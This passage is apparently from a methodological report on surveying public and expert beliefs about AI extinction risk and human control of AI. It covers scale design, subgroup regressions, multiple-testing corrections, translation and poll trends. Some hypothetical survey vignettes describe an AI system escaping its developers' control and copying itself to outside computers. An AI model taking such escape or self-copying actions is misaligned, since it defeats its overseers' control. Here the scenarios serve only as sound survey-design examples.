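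Surveys before and after an event are easier to run but give weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The researchers asked separately how large the existential risk is, how confident people were in their answer, and how much priority the risk should get. The separate questions can show whether people whose risk estimates rise also give the issue higher priority, which the AI Risk index would not show. But people who choose to attend the talk may be unusually open to persuasion. Some might also change their answers just because they are asked twice, and without a comparison group the researchers can't distinguish those changes from the talk's effect.

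Supporting a policy in a survey is also very different from acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues find little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings about AI have increased public interest in regulating it. The AIMS supplement came closest to measuring action by asking whether people "would consider donating" to an organisation that works to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, but respondents could agree without giving any money. Researchers could instead give each respondent a $5 bonus and let them donate part of it, then check whether people with higher risk scores gave more.

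### Established scales of AI attitudes

Psychologists have published several scales of attitudes to AI, and at least one includes a statement about extinction. The Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) measures fear with three statements: that the respondent is afraid of AI, that AI "will destroy humankind", and that AI will put many people out of work. Two more statements, on trust and on benefits to humankind, measure acceptance.

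Like the AI Risk index, the fear scale averages a forecast of extinction with two quite different items. Its alpha was 0.77 in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, a study of AI attitudes and social media use, but 0.66 in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*. For a three-item scale, these values imply average correlations between items of about 0.53 and 0.39. The psychotherapy study describes willingness to use AI products as rising with ATAI acceptance scores and falling with fear scores. This is useful evidence about fear of AI as a whole, but the scale doesn't measure belief in extinction specifically, because someone who fears only job losses can get the same score as someone who fears only extinction.

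Larger scales tend to separate positive and negative attitudes. The General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale has 12 positive items and 8 negative ones. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* notes that the scale's creators advise against combining them into one total. In *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2025) also arrived at two subscales, with eight items each. They used Rasch analysis, which models each answer as depending on how strongly a person holds an attitude and how hard the item is to agree with. Researchers can then remove items that don't fit the model. They concluded that positive and negative attitudes are distinct rather than opposite ends of one scale.

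This may be a problem for the AI Risk index, which treats confidence in human control as the opposite of fear. If the two are distinct, reversing the control item and averaging it with the others mixes two attitudes. The evidence isn't conclusive, since positive and negative statements can form separate groups just because some people agree with both kinds. Still, it counts against assuming that confidence and fear are opposites. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it uses a single question to ask whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". People who expect both enormous benefits and enormous dangers have to answer near the middle, and so do people who expect neither. The survey separately asks how predictable AI's consequences are.

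Scales with "threat" or "anxiety" in their names often measure concerns much more personal than the fate of humanity. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* measures perceived threats to a person's own opportunities, abilities, career and status. The 21-item scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* covers anxiety about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its effects on society, and humanoid machines.

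The word "existential" can be misleading too. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, adapted six items from an "Existential Threat Scale". One is about being scared "that something is going to happen to me", and another is about something bad happening to society. Someone worried about identity theft and mass unemployment could strongly agree with both.

Researchers also disagree about whether threat is a feeling or a judgement. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* uses items adapted partly from the Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale, whose theory defines threat as a judgement about possible bad consequences, not as fear. Yet its sample item begins "I am concerned that", so even a scale based on this distinction can mix the two. The AIMS extinction item is better in this respect because it concerns only what people expect.

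Several of these studies measure control separately from threat. *Suspicious of AI?* measures lack of control with two items on whether AI makes important areas of a person's life uncontrollable. The study of students' perceived threat also treats controllability as a separate variable that may help explain why some students feel more threatened than others. Researchers can't study that relationship with the AI Risk index because it averages controllability and threat into one score.

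A scale for studying these beliefs together would need several items each on control, extinction and importance, with some of each worded in the opposite direction. Factor analysis could then show whether people treat them as one attitude or three. Researchers could also test the scale by varying the danger, as Molan and colleagues did. A random third of the sample could read about an AI system that escaped its developers' control, another third about terrorists using an obedient AI to design a virus, and the rest about something unrelated. The first story should lower confidence in control more than the second, while both could raise fear of extinction. If the terrorist story lowered confidence in control just as much, the control items would be measuring a general sense of danger.

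## Comparing groups

Pollsters often break their results down by age, party or country. Comparisons between these groups are easier to get wrong than national totals because each group is smaller than the whole sample, which increases sampling error, and because people in different groups may understand the same question differently.

### Raw gaps and regression coefficients

A raw gap is the difference between two groups' results. A regression coefficient estimates how much of that difference remains between people who are alike in other measured ways.

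In a hypothetical survey, 70% of men and 30% of women use AI often. Among both men and women, 35% of frequent users and 60% of other respondents agree with the extinction item. Agreement is therefore 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 60 = 42.5% among men and 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 60 = 52.5% among women. The raw gap is 10 points, but in a regression that includes AI use, the coefficient for being a woman is zero, because men and women who use AI equally often are equally likely to agree.

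Both results are correct. The raw gap is enough for a campaigner who wants to know whether women are more receptive, but a researcher who wants to know why needs the coefficient. But holding more things constant isn't always better. If some women avoid AI because they think it is dangerous, their low use is a result of that belief, and holding AI use constant hides part of the difference the researcher wants to explain.

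The published regression from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of Americans is a useful example, although it predicts support for developing AI rather than any of the three beliefs. The coefficients below, from GovAI, are in standard deviations of support.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Female | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Democrat | Republican | 0.20 | 0.06 |
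| College degree | High school or less | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Aged 38–53 | Under 38 | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| Aged 73 or older | Under 38 | −0.16 | 0.10 |

Someone in the comparison group for every characteristic has a predicted score of −0.27. A man with a college degree who is a Democrat but is otherwise the same has a predicted score of −0.27 + 0.17 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.28.

The true coefficient probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For people aged 38 to 53 that means between −0.28 and −0.04, and for people aged 73 or older between −0.36 and 0.04. The two estimates are identical, but the one for the oldest group is less precise, so only its range includes zero. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that middle-aged people differ from the young but the oldest people don't.

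The AIMS supplement has the same problem. The table shows the margin of error for a result near 50% in several groups, calculated from the sample shares that Anthis and colleagues report.

| Group | Share of sample | Respondents | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51% | 560 | 4 points |
| Aged 55 or older | 39% | 429 | 5 points |
| Aged 18–34 | 28% | 308 | 6 points |
| Postgraduate degree | 13% | 143 | 8 points |
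| Black | 11% | 121 | 9 points |
| Asian | 6% | 66 | 12 points |

The margin of error on the difference between two groups is larger than either group's margin. For the difference between the youngest and oldest groups in the table, it is about 7 points, so the supplement could easily miss a real age gap of 5 points.

### Testing many differences at once

By convention, researchers often call a difference between groups statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large when the groups are really the same, is below 5%. A researcher who tests 20 characteristics against each of eight indices makes 160 comparisons, and about eight would be significant by chance even if no group differed from any other.

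One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It limits the chance of making even one false claim, but it also hides many real differences. A gentler method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all the differences reported as real. In its most common version, researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and calculate

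adjusted p-value = p-value × number of tests ÷ rank.

Here is how the two corrections work on five invented results.

| Rank | Original p-value | False discovery rate | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1 |

With a cutoff of 0.05, three differences are significant before correction, two after controlling the false discovery rate and one after Bonferroni.

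Anthis and colleagues measured a rise in support for a ban on sentient AI between 2021 and 2023, with a p-value of 0.046. After adjustment this became 0.1005, slightly above their cutoff of 0.1. If they used the formula above, the result ranked a little under halfway down their list. An adjusted p-value of 0.1005 is practically the same evidence as 0.0995, which would have met the cutoff.

### What the AIMS regressions can show

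Pauketat and colleagues used weighted regressions to predict each of eight indices from people's characteristics, and marked the results that stopped being significant after they controlled the false discovery rate. They hadn't preregistered these analyses. Age, gender, political orientation, being religious and exposure to AI were the most consistent predictors, each significant for at least five indices.

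A characteristic can be a significant predictor of five of the eight indices without predicting AI Risk or any other measure of beliefs about danger. Only three of the indices are about danger: AI Risk, Perceived Threat and support for bans. The other five cover trust, positive emotions, the minds of language models, concern for language models, and concern for AIs in general. Being religious, for instance, might affect people's views on the moral standing of machines much more than their expectations of extinction.

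A list of consistent predictors also leaves out the direction and size of each effect. Readers need the coefficients for AI Risk in the institute's regression table, which are in points on the index's own scale. If the regression measures age in years, a coefficient of 0.01 looks small next to 0.3 for gender, but it amounts to half a point between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old. For characteristics with several categories, Pauketat and colleagues compared each category with the largest one. The largest of the five income bands that Anthis and colleagues list is $100,000 or more, so a positive coefficient for a lower band would mean a higher score than the richest households, not than the average American.

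Even the right coefficient would describe the average of three beliefs. The two groups below, with invented scores, have the same AI Risk score.

| Group | Control, reversed | Extinction | Safety | AI Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Older people | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |

The younger group expects more danger, and the older group considers safety more important. A regression on the index would show no age difference, but separate regressions on the three items would show a difference on each one.

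Bullock and colleagues also use this survey's demographic data to predict support for slowing down AI and banning some kinds of it. Their full models hold perceived risk and trust constant. If older people supported bans entirely because they saw more danger, the coefficient for age in the full model would be about zero, even though older people were more worried about AI.

Demographics, politics and exposure to AI by themselves explained less than a tenth of the variance in support for either policy. Gaps between groups can still be large enough to make headlines. If a sample is split evenly between two groups, and 55% of one and 45% of the other agree with a statement, group membership explains just 1% of the variance in agreement, and the other 99% is within the groups.

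### Age, gender and education

The evidence on age differs between the beliefs. Based on their June 2023 poll, Elsey and Moss expected 18- to 24-year-olds to disagree most with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. In the follow-up survey, the younger people who disagreed were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean they think extinction from AI is unlikely.

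The message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues also count against the idea that young adults dismiss the danger. Existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds, although the abstract describes it as the weakest "across all demographics". If the sample matched the population, this group had only about 120 people, so the theme's exact rank is uncertain. The tests are also weak evidence of what people believe. Still, young people may take extinction at least as seriously as older people do and be less willing to put it ahead of problems such as climate change.

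Older people and women seem more uneasy about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*, which predates the release of ChatGPT, reports that both groups were more likely to be concerned about some possible AI developments. In Zhang and Dafoe's regression, women and people over 37 were also less supportive of developing AI. Rethink Priorities' polls in 2023 found women more supportive of a pause and of regulation, and more inclined to expect harm from AI.

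None of these results is specifically about control, extinction or the importance of safety. A woman who expects AI to do more harm than good may be thinking of fake nude images or lost jobs. Comparing men and women on the AIMS items would also require accounting for "don't know" answers, which women choose more often than men in many surveys. Leaving those answers out of the percentages can change the gap between the sexes, as it changed the gap between Americans and Europeans on careful management.

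How education relates to views of AI depends largely on whether a survey measures support or perceived risk. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, college graduates were more supportive of developing AI. But *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Lee and others in which people with more education, interest in politics and knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Educated people may see both more risks and more benefits, and support development because they think the benefits outweigh the risks.

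Survey researchers have often found that people with less education are more likely to agree with statements regardless of content, a tendency called acquiescence. This would make less educated people look more worried than they are on the extinction item and more confident than they are on the control item. If a survey finds both patterns, acquiescence is a more likely explanation than a real difference in beliefs.

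### Politics

Concern about extinction has recently become much more partisan. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If each poll included about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 8 points. The 3-point gap in 2023 could easily have been due to chance, but the 17-point gap in 2026 is unlikely to be.

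The AIMS coefficients for political orientation come from the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey and are probably out of date, because liberals' answers changed and conservatives' hardly did. The relationship between politics and fear of AI may be quite different now.

The reason the gap opened is less clear. Liberals may have come to think extinction more likely, or lost confidence in the companies and government officials in charge of AI. Some people may also have changed what they call themselves. If people worried about powerful technology companies became more likely to call themselves liberal, liberals as a group would become more concerned even if no individual's view of AI changed. To find out, a pollster would need to survey the same people repeatedly and include a separate question about the probability of extinction.

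The wish to keep AI under human control is much less partisan than concern about extinction appears to be. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll by AP-NORC in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. About 45% of adults are Republicans or lean that way. Even if everyone else gave this answer, at least (80 − 55) ÷ 45 = 56% of Republicans and Republican leaners must have given it too. The same calculation works for Democrats. But this is a view about what should happen, and two people who both want humans to keep control of AI can disagree about whether they will.

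The same poll found that concern about AI's effect on jobs was bipartisan and that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage it. Politics could therefore have little effect in a regression that predicts general concern about AI, even in 2026, when YouGov found a large political gap on extinction.

Including too many measures of politics can also hide its effect. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, averaged people's answers about 16 possible concerns and predicted the average from age, gender, education, knowledge of AI and other characteristics. The model included how conservative or progressive people were in general, on fiscal matters and on social matters. These three answers usually go together, so the coefficient for social conservatism is estimated by comparing people who differ on social matters but are equally conservative in general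 and on fiscal matters. There are few such people, which makes the coefficient imprecise. All three coefficients could fail to reach significance even if politics as a whole mattered a great deal. A better test would remove all three measures together and check how much worse the model's predictions became.

### Religion and AI use

Religious belief could shift answers to the three AIMS items in different directions. Some believers may think that God would not let a machine wipe out humanity, and others may expect the world to end as scripture describes. Either belief could lead them to disagree that AI is likely to cause extinction, but they could still consider AI safety important. Religious Americans are also older and more conservative on average than other Americans, so a raw gap between the two groups partly reflects age and politics. The AIMS regressions separate these influences,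 but "being religious" still covers people with very different ideas about the future.

Pauketat and colleagues call the AIMS measure of exposure "exposure to AI narratives", but it averages how often people read or watch material about AI with how often they interact with AI devices. These may have opposite effects. Regular users may come to see AI as an ordinary tool, while people who mostly follow it in the news may hear about escaped agents and extinction warnings. If using AI lowered the risk score by 0.2 points per step on the frequency scale and reading about AI raised it by the same amount, the averaged measure could show no effect, whereas a separate coefficient for each would show both effects.

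Anthis and colleagues report differences by age, gender and how often people interact with AI that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The differences by AI use don't establish that using AI changes people's opinions, since people who are afraid of AI may use it less, and frequent users may use it because their employers require it.

### Experts and the public

In a study with German research funding, Brauner and colleagues surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 possible developments over the next ten years, using a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

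| In ten years, AI… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |
| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 |

The public considered the destruction of humanity and the loss of control much more likely than the experts did, but job losses slightly less likely. On control, the two groups were on opposite sides of the midpoint. On the original scale from 1 to 6, the public's average for the destruction of humanity was 3.0 and the experts' was 1.6. These scores aren't probabilities, and nobody knows what percentage chance a 3 stands for.

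Each person saw only 15 of the 71 developments, so about 25 experts and 232 members of the public rated each one. The margin of error on a gap between the groups, estimated from the spread of ratings across all developments, is about 28 points. The gaps for extinction (56 points) and control (42 points) are both larger. Someone who searched all 71 developments for the most striking gap should also correct for the number of comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction, the extinction gap would still be significant at the 0.05 level, but the control gap would not. Someone who was interested in control from the start wouldn't need this correction.

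Careless answers could explain part of the difference. People also rated how positive or negative each development would be, and the average for the destruction of humanity was −80.8 among experts but only −43.4 among the public. It is hard to believe that ordinary Germans would mind so much less. Random answers average about zero, so they pull a group's result towards the middle. If everyone who was paying attention felt as the experts did, 46% of the public's answers would have to be random to produce −43.4. That share is implausibly high, but even correcting for it would lower the public's likelihood rating only from −19.8 to −37, still far above the experts' −76. Random answers can't explain the difference on the loss of control, because they can't turn a negative average into a positive one.

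The experts and the public differed in gender and age as well as expertise. Of the experts, 78% were men and the median age was 36.5, while 48% of the public sample were men and the median age was 51. Since women and older people tend to be more concerned about AI, some of the gap between the groups' views may be due to gender and age rather than expert knowledge. The researchers recorded everyone's age and gender, so a regression could control for both.

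"Expert" was also a broad category. The researchers recruited experts through published email addresses and their own contacts, and 11 of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's work, specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was slightly higher than that of college graduates answering in percentages. So the public isn't always more pessimistic than experts, and the result can depend on who counts as an expert and how people answer.

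Experts also disagree strongly with each other. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to a catastrophe caused by AI. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

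Field suggests that some experts are sceptical about the risks because they don't know AI safety research. The evidence is weaker than the 26-point gap makes it look, because only 23% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well. That is 20 to 26 people, depending on how many answered, so the 15% is three or four people.

Profession could explain some of the gap. There were very probably just seven AI safety researchers, because their average scores are all sevenths rounded to two decimal places (1.29, 1.57, 1.86 and so on). Their average for turning AI off was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, so their seven answers added up to 9. None of them can have agreed, because a single 4 ("agree") would bring the total to at least 10. If all seven knew the term, removing them leaves 13 to 19 people who knew it, of whom 21% to 23% agreed. The gap with the other experts then shrinks to 18 to 20 points,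 and with so few people its margin of error is more than 20 points.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. People may read about scalable oversight because they already doubt that AI will be easy to switch off. Field's survey included a small test of whether reading changes people's views. Respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three texts were about the dangers of advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article. None clearly changed people's views, but only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, and reading one short extract is very different from knowing a field of research.

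Experts, like the AIMS respondents, separate the importance of safety from the size of the danger. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These people may think that the danger is smaller than people generally claim but large enough for researchers to work on.

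Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme, and only about 10% of the people invited to the survey took part. The results help show which beliefs go together, but they are poor evidence of how many AI experts hold them.

### Countries and translation

Governments have commissioned international polls on AI safety for several years. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, covered nine countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and found widespread support for safety testing. The June 2025 survey by Trippenbach and colleagues covered the United States and four European countries but not China, one of the two leading countries in AI development.

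Brauner and colleagues summarize several academic comparisons. Kelley and others studied more than 10,000 people in eight countries and found that people in richer countries were mostly worried about AI, while people in developing countries such as India and Nigeria were more enthusiastic. In a more recent study, Wang concluded that individual differences shape people's views of AI more than culture does. Both findings can be true, because two countries can have clearly different averages even if people within each country differ from one another far more.

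Some differences between countries may come from translation. The Chinese word *anquan* and the German word *Sicherheit* can each mean either "safety" or "security", so a person who reads the AIMS safety item in Chinese or German could be thinking of hackers or national defence, and might agree for reasons an American respondent would not have considered. The usual check is to have a second translator put the question back into English, but this would probably miss the problem because "safety" is a correct translation of both words. Interviewers can catch it by asking a few people in each country what they think the question means.

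The control item has a similar problem in German, where *kontrollieren* can mean "to inspect" as well as "to control". This may affect even Brauner and colleagues' comparison of experts with the public, because the experts answered in English and the public in German. If the German version used this verb, some members of the public may have agreed only that humans will no longer be able to check everything AI does.

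How people answer surveys also differs between countries. Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries believe that AI is likely to cause human extinction, but 5% in one country and 20% in the other agree with any statement they see. If everyone else answers sincerely, agreement will be 0.95 × 40 + 5 = 43% in the first country and 0.80 × 40 + 20 = 52% in the second. The poll would show a 9-point difference even though the belief is equally common in both countries.

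Sampling can also create false differences between groups. Online panels in poorer countries often reach mainly educated people in cities, while those in richer countries reach most kinds of people. Some respondents in China may also hesitate to say they doubt that the authorities can control AI. Asking about companies or engineers instead of governments might make them less hesitant, but it would change what the question measures.

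### Measurement invariance

Comparing groups on an index requires measurement invariance, meaning that the index works the same way in each group. Researchers usually test this with a model in which each answer depends on an underlying attitude:

average answer = intercept + loading × average attitude.

The loading is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes, and the intercept is a constant that makes an item easier or harder to agree with. If a translator translates "likely" in the extinction item as a word closer to "possible", the intercept rises. If this adds 0.6 points to the average answer in one country, the AI Risk index there will be 0.2 points higher, because the item is one of three, even though people's attitudes are the same.

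| Level of invariance | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go together | The general structure of the attitude |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the attitude relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Most headlines about groups compare averages, which requires the strictest level of measurement invariance, but other research questions require less. Brauner and colleagues mention a study by Sindermann and others that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, in both Chinese and German samples. Metric invariance is enough to compare the strength of that link in the two countries, but not to tell in which country people fear AI more on average.

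The AI Risk index has only three items, too few for an ordinary test of whether they reflect one attitude within a single group. But researchers can still test whether the loadings and intercepts match across groups, because a model that requires them to be equal can fail to fit the data. The AIMS data would allow this test for men and women, or for liberals and conservatives. If only the safety item had a different intercept, researchers could let that intercept differ between the groups and compare them mainly on the other two items.

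Researchers can't test a single item this way, and nearly all the polls that compare parties or countries on these beliefs use single items. Researchers could instead ask everyone to rate the same short story. For example, a survey could describe a company whose AI system twice copied itself to outside computers before engineers shut it down, and ask how well humans controlled the system. If Chinese respondents rated the engineers' control much higher than American respondents did, the two groups would be using different standards for "control". The same story could show whether experts and the public mean the same thing by the word. Researchers could then adjust people's answers about the future of AI for these differences, but only if everyone understood the story in the same way and each person used the same standard for the story and the main question.

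## Measuring change over time

A change in survey results shows a change in opinion only if the question measured the same thing both times. Few surveys on AI allow such comparisons. Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, identifies two twice-yearly YouGov surveys as rare exceptions, but one is about losing jobs to automation and the other is about whether robots will surpass human intelligence.

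### Conditions for a trend

To measure a trend, a pollster needs to keep the wording, the answer options, the question's position in the survey and the kind of sample the same. Pew Research Center (2026) comes close to doing this with a question on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Date | More concerned than excited |
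|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Pew warns that the 2021 question was worded slightly differently. The first two results are almost identical, which suggests that the change made little difference, but it could also have hidden a trend. If the new wording lowered measured concern by 5 points while Americans became 6 points more concerned, the results would look the same. The later readings, which don't have this problem, show that concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the following summer, then hardly moved for three years.

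Some specific worries kept growing. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer US jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup (2026) found a rise from 73% to 79% in a year, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a rise from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. The three questions differ, so their percentages should not be combined into one series. But each pollster repeated its own question and found an increase, and the three results together are better evidence than any one alone.

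### False trends

The table lists six results on AI and human survival, in order of date.

| Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov) | 53% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 41% |
| March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 45% |
| May–June 2026 | Human extinction from AI is likely (Jain) | 27% |
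| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Public First) | 63% |
| Late September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% |

No two rows use the same question, and the 27% comes from registered voters, while the other polls covered adults in general. Someone who read the rows as a single series would conclude that fear of AI halved between October and June and then nearly tripled by the end of September, and a writer could support almost any trend by picking two rows.

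SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) seems to make this mistake. It cites the 53% from October 2025 and the 63% from September 2026, and concludes that warnings in the news "did move the numbers". The warnings may have had that effect, but people who called the risk "moderate" in one poll might not have called the outcome "likely" in the other.

### AIMS and Monmouth

The main AIMS survey meets the conditions well. Anthis and colleagues put the same questions to 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 and to 1,169 in April and May 2023. The 2023 respondents agreed more than the 2021 respondents that AI may be harmful to each of the three groups they were asked about.

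| AI may harm… | 2021 | 2023 | Rise in agreement | Relative fall in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% | 5.5 points | 18% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% | 5.9 points | 17% |
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% | 8.0 points | 16% |

The margin of error on each rise is about 4 points, so the rises are unlikely to be due to chance. Worry about personal harm seems to have grown fastest, but it also started with the most people disagreeing. The last column shows each rise divided by the share who disagreed in 2021, and these figures are nearly the same for all three questions. About one in six of the people who would have disagreed in 2021 had apparently come to agree.

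The two waves were 17 months apart. In between, a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and thousands of people signed the letter calling for a pause. Two waves aren't enough to separate the effects of these events or to show whether opinion changed steadily or all at once, although Pew's series suggests that much of the change came in 2023.

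The Monmouth University Polling Institute has asked about extinction over a longer period. The share of Americans at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in spring 2015 to 55% in January 2023. Both polls used the same wording and answer options, and both interviewed random samples by telephone. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 5.7 points for the 2023 poll, after allowing for weighting. If weighting reduced the 2015 poll's precision by as much, the margin of error on the difference is between 7 and 8 points, so the 11-point rise is probably real.

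The 2023 sample was older than the 2015 sample, and older people were more worried. But with the 2023 sample's age distribution, the 2015 result would have been only about half a point higher.

A harder problem is that Monmouth added new questions before the one about extinction in 2023. In both years, it first asked whether AI would do more harm than good and whether it would hurt jobs and quality of life, and the answers barely changed. In 2023, it then asked about ChatGPT, news articles written by AI, students cheating with ChatGPT, and whether AI needs a federal regulator like the one for drugs, none of which it had asked about in 2015. Fear of extinction may really have grown while other opinions stayed the same, but some of the increase could come from respondents having just spent several minutes on AI's recent progress and dangers.

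### YouGov's extinction question

YouGov has repeated an extinction question more often than any other pollster discussed here. It asks how concerned people are that AI will end the human race.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, and the two for 2025 come from YouGov (2025). A typical poll has about 1,100 respondents, so the margin of error on the difference between two polls is around 5 points. The fall to 36% and the later recovery are therefore probably real, but the 2-point rise after June 2025 could be due to chance.

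The measured change depends heavily on the starting point. Concern rose by 9 points between late 2024 and spring 2026, but fell by 1 point over the whole three years. This series could therefore be cited accurately in a headline about "soaring" fear or in one about unchanged opinion.

The question's position also varied. In April 2023 it was the last of three. AI Impacts lists the other two as one about whether AI will become more intelligent than people and one about a six-month pause, which came with an argument for the pause. Reading that argument may have made respondents more concerned. In 2026 the question followed at least 29 others, including some about AI's use in weapons and surveillance.

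Comparing only the percentages who were concerned also misses a change in how many people were unsure. In YouGov's November 2023 poll, 47% were not concerned and 11% were not sure, compared with 38% and 18% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Among people with an opinion, concern rose 6 points, from 48% to 54%, compared with 2 points among all respondents. Americans seem to have become less confident that AI won't end the human race, though not all of them have become concerned that it will.

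The AIMS supplement used the same question in mid-2023 and got 51.5%, but that result doesn't belong in the series because the sample came from different panels. Placing it between YouGov's April and November readings would create a sharp rise and an even sharper fall, both of which could be due entirely to switching between survey organisations.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. The heads of several rival companies agreed with him, but President Trump dismissed the fears.

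To find out whether this changed public opinion, researchers need answers to the same question from shortly before and shortly after. The clearest published comparison is from the Quinnipiac University Poll. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as "little changed" since March. This is evidence that the public did not turn against AI in general, but the warnings were about extinction, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction and still expect chatbots to be useful at work. There is no earlier result to compare with the 73% from Quinnipiac's question on human survival.

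Opinion had also been getting worse before September. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), between April 2025 and March 2026 the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who thought the people leading AI development didn't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. Anyone who compared autumn 2026 with spring 2025 could easily mistake these earlier changes for effects of the warnings.

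YouGov's extinction question is a more direct but rougher test. In September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. If 30% of respondents were liberals, 35% were conservatives, and the share concerned among everyone else was between those two figures, then 49% to 55% of all respondents were concerned, compared with 45% in the spring. But concern had been rising by a little over half a point a month since late 2024, and at that rate it would have reached about 48% by mid-September without any warnings. On these assumptions, the warnings added between 1 and 7 points, and sampling error alone could move the estimate by 5 points in either direction.

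The political gap may also have begun earlier. When YouGov asked in February and March about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Party isn't the same as ideology, and the question didn't name AI, but the difference was in the same direction six months before Coxon resigned.

Two YouGov articles from September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, describe growing concern in their titles. The second appeared in the week of the warnings. Either title could equally describe an increase since the previous year or since the previous week. No poll from October to early December is known to have repeated an extinction or control question that the same pollster had asked before the warnings. The warnings probably raised fear of extinction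 somewhat, at least among liberals, but the published polls can't establish this.

### New samples or the same people

Researchers can measure change by surveying a new sample each time or by surveying the same people again. AIMS draws new samples and excludes anyone who took part before. This prevents the first survey from affecting answers to the second, as it might if being asked about AI led people to read about it.

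Surveying a new sample each time shows only the net change in opinion. Suppose agreement with the extinction item rises from 45% to 50%. 5% of people may have switched to agreeing, or 25% may have switched to agreeing while 20% stopped agreeing. The second case would suggest that many people have no firm view, but two separate samples would give the same result in both cases.

Interviewing the same people also measures the net change more precisely. If *r* is the correlation between people's answers in the two waves,

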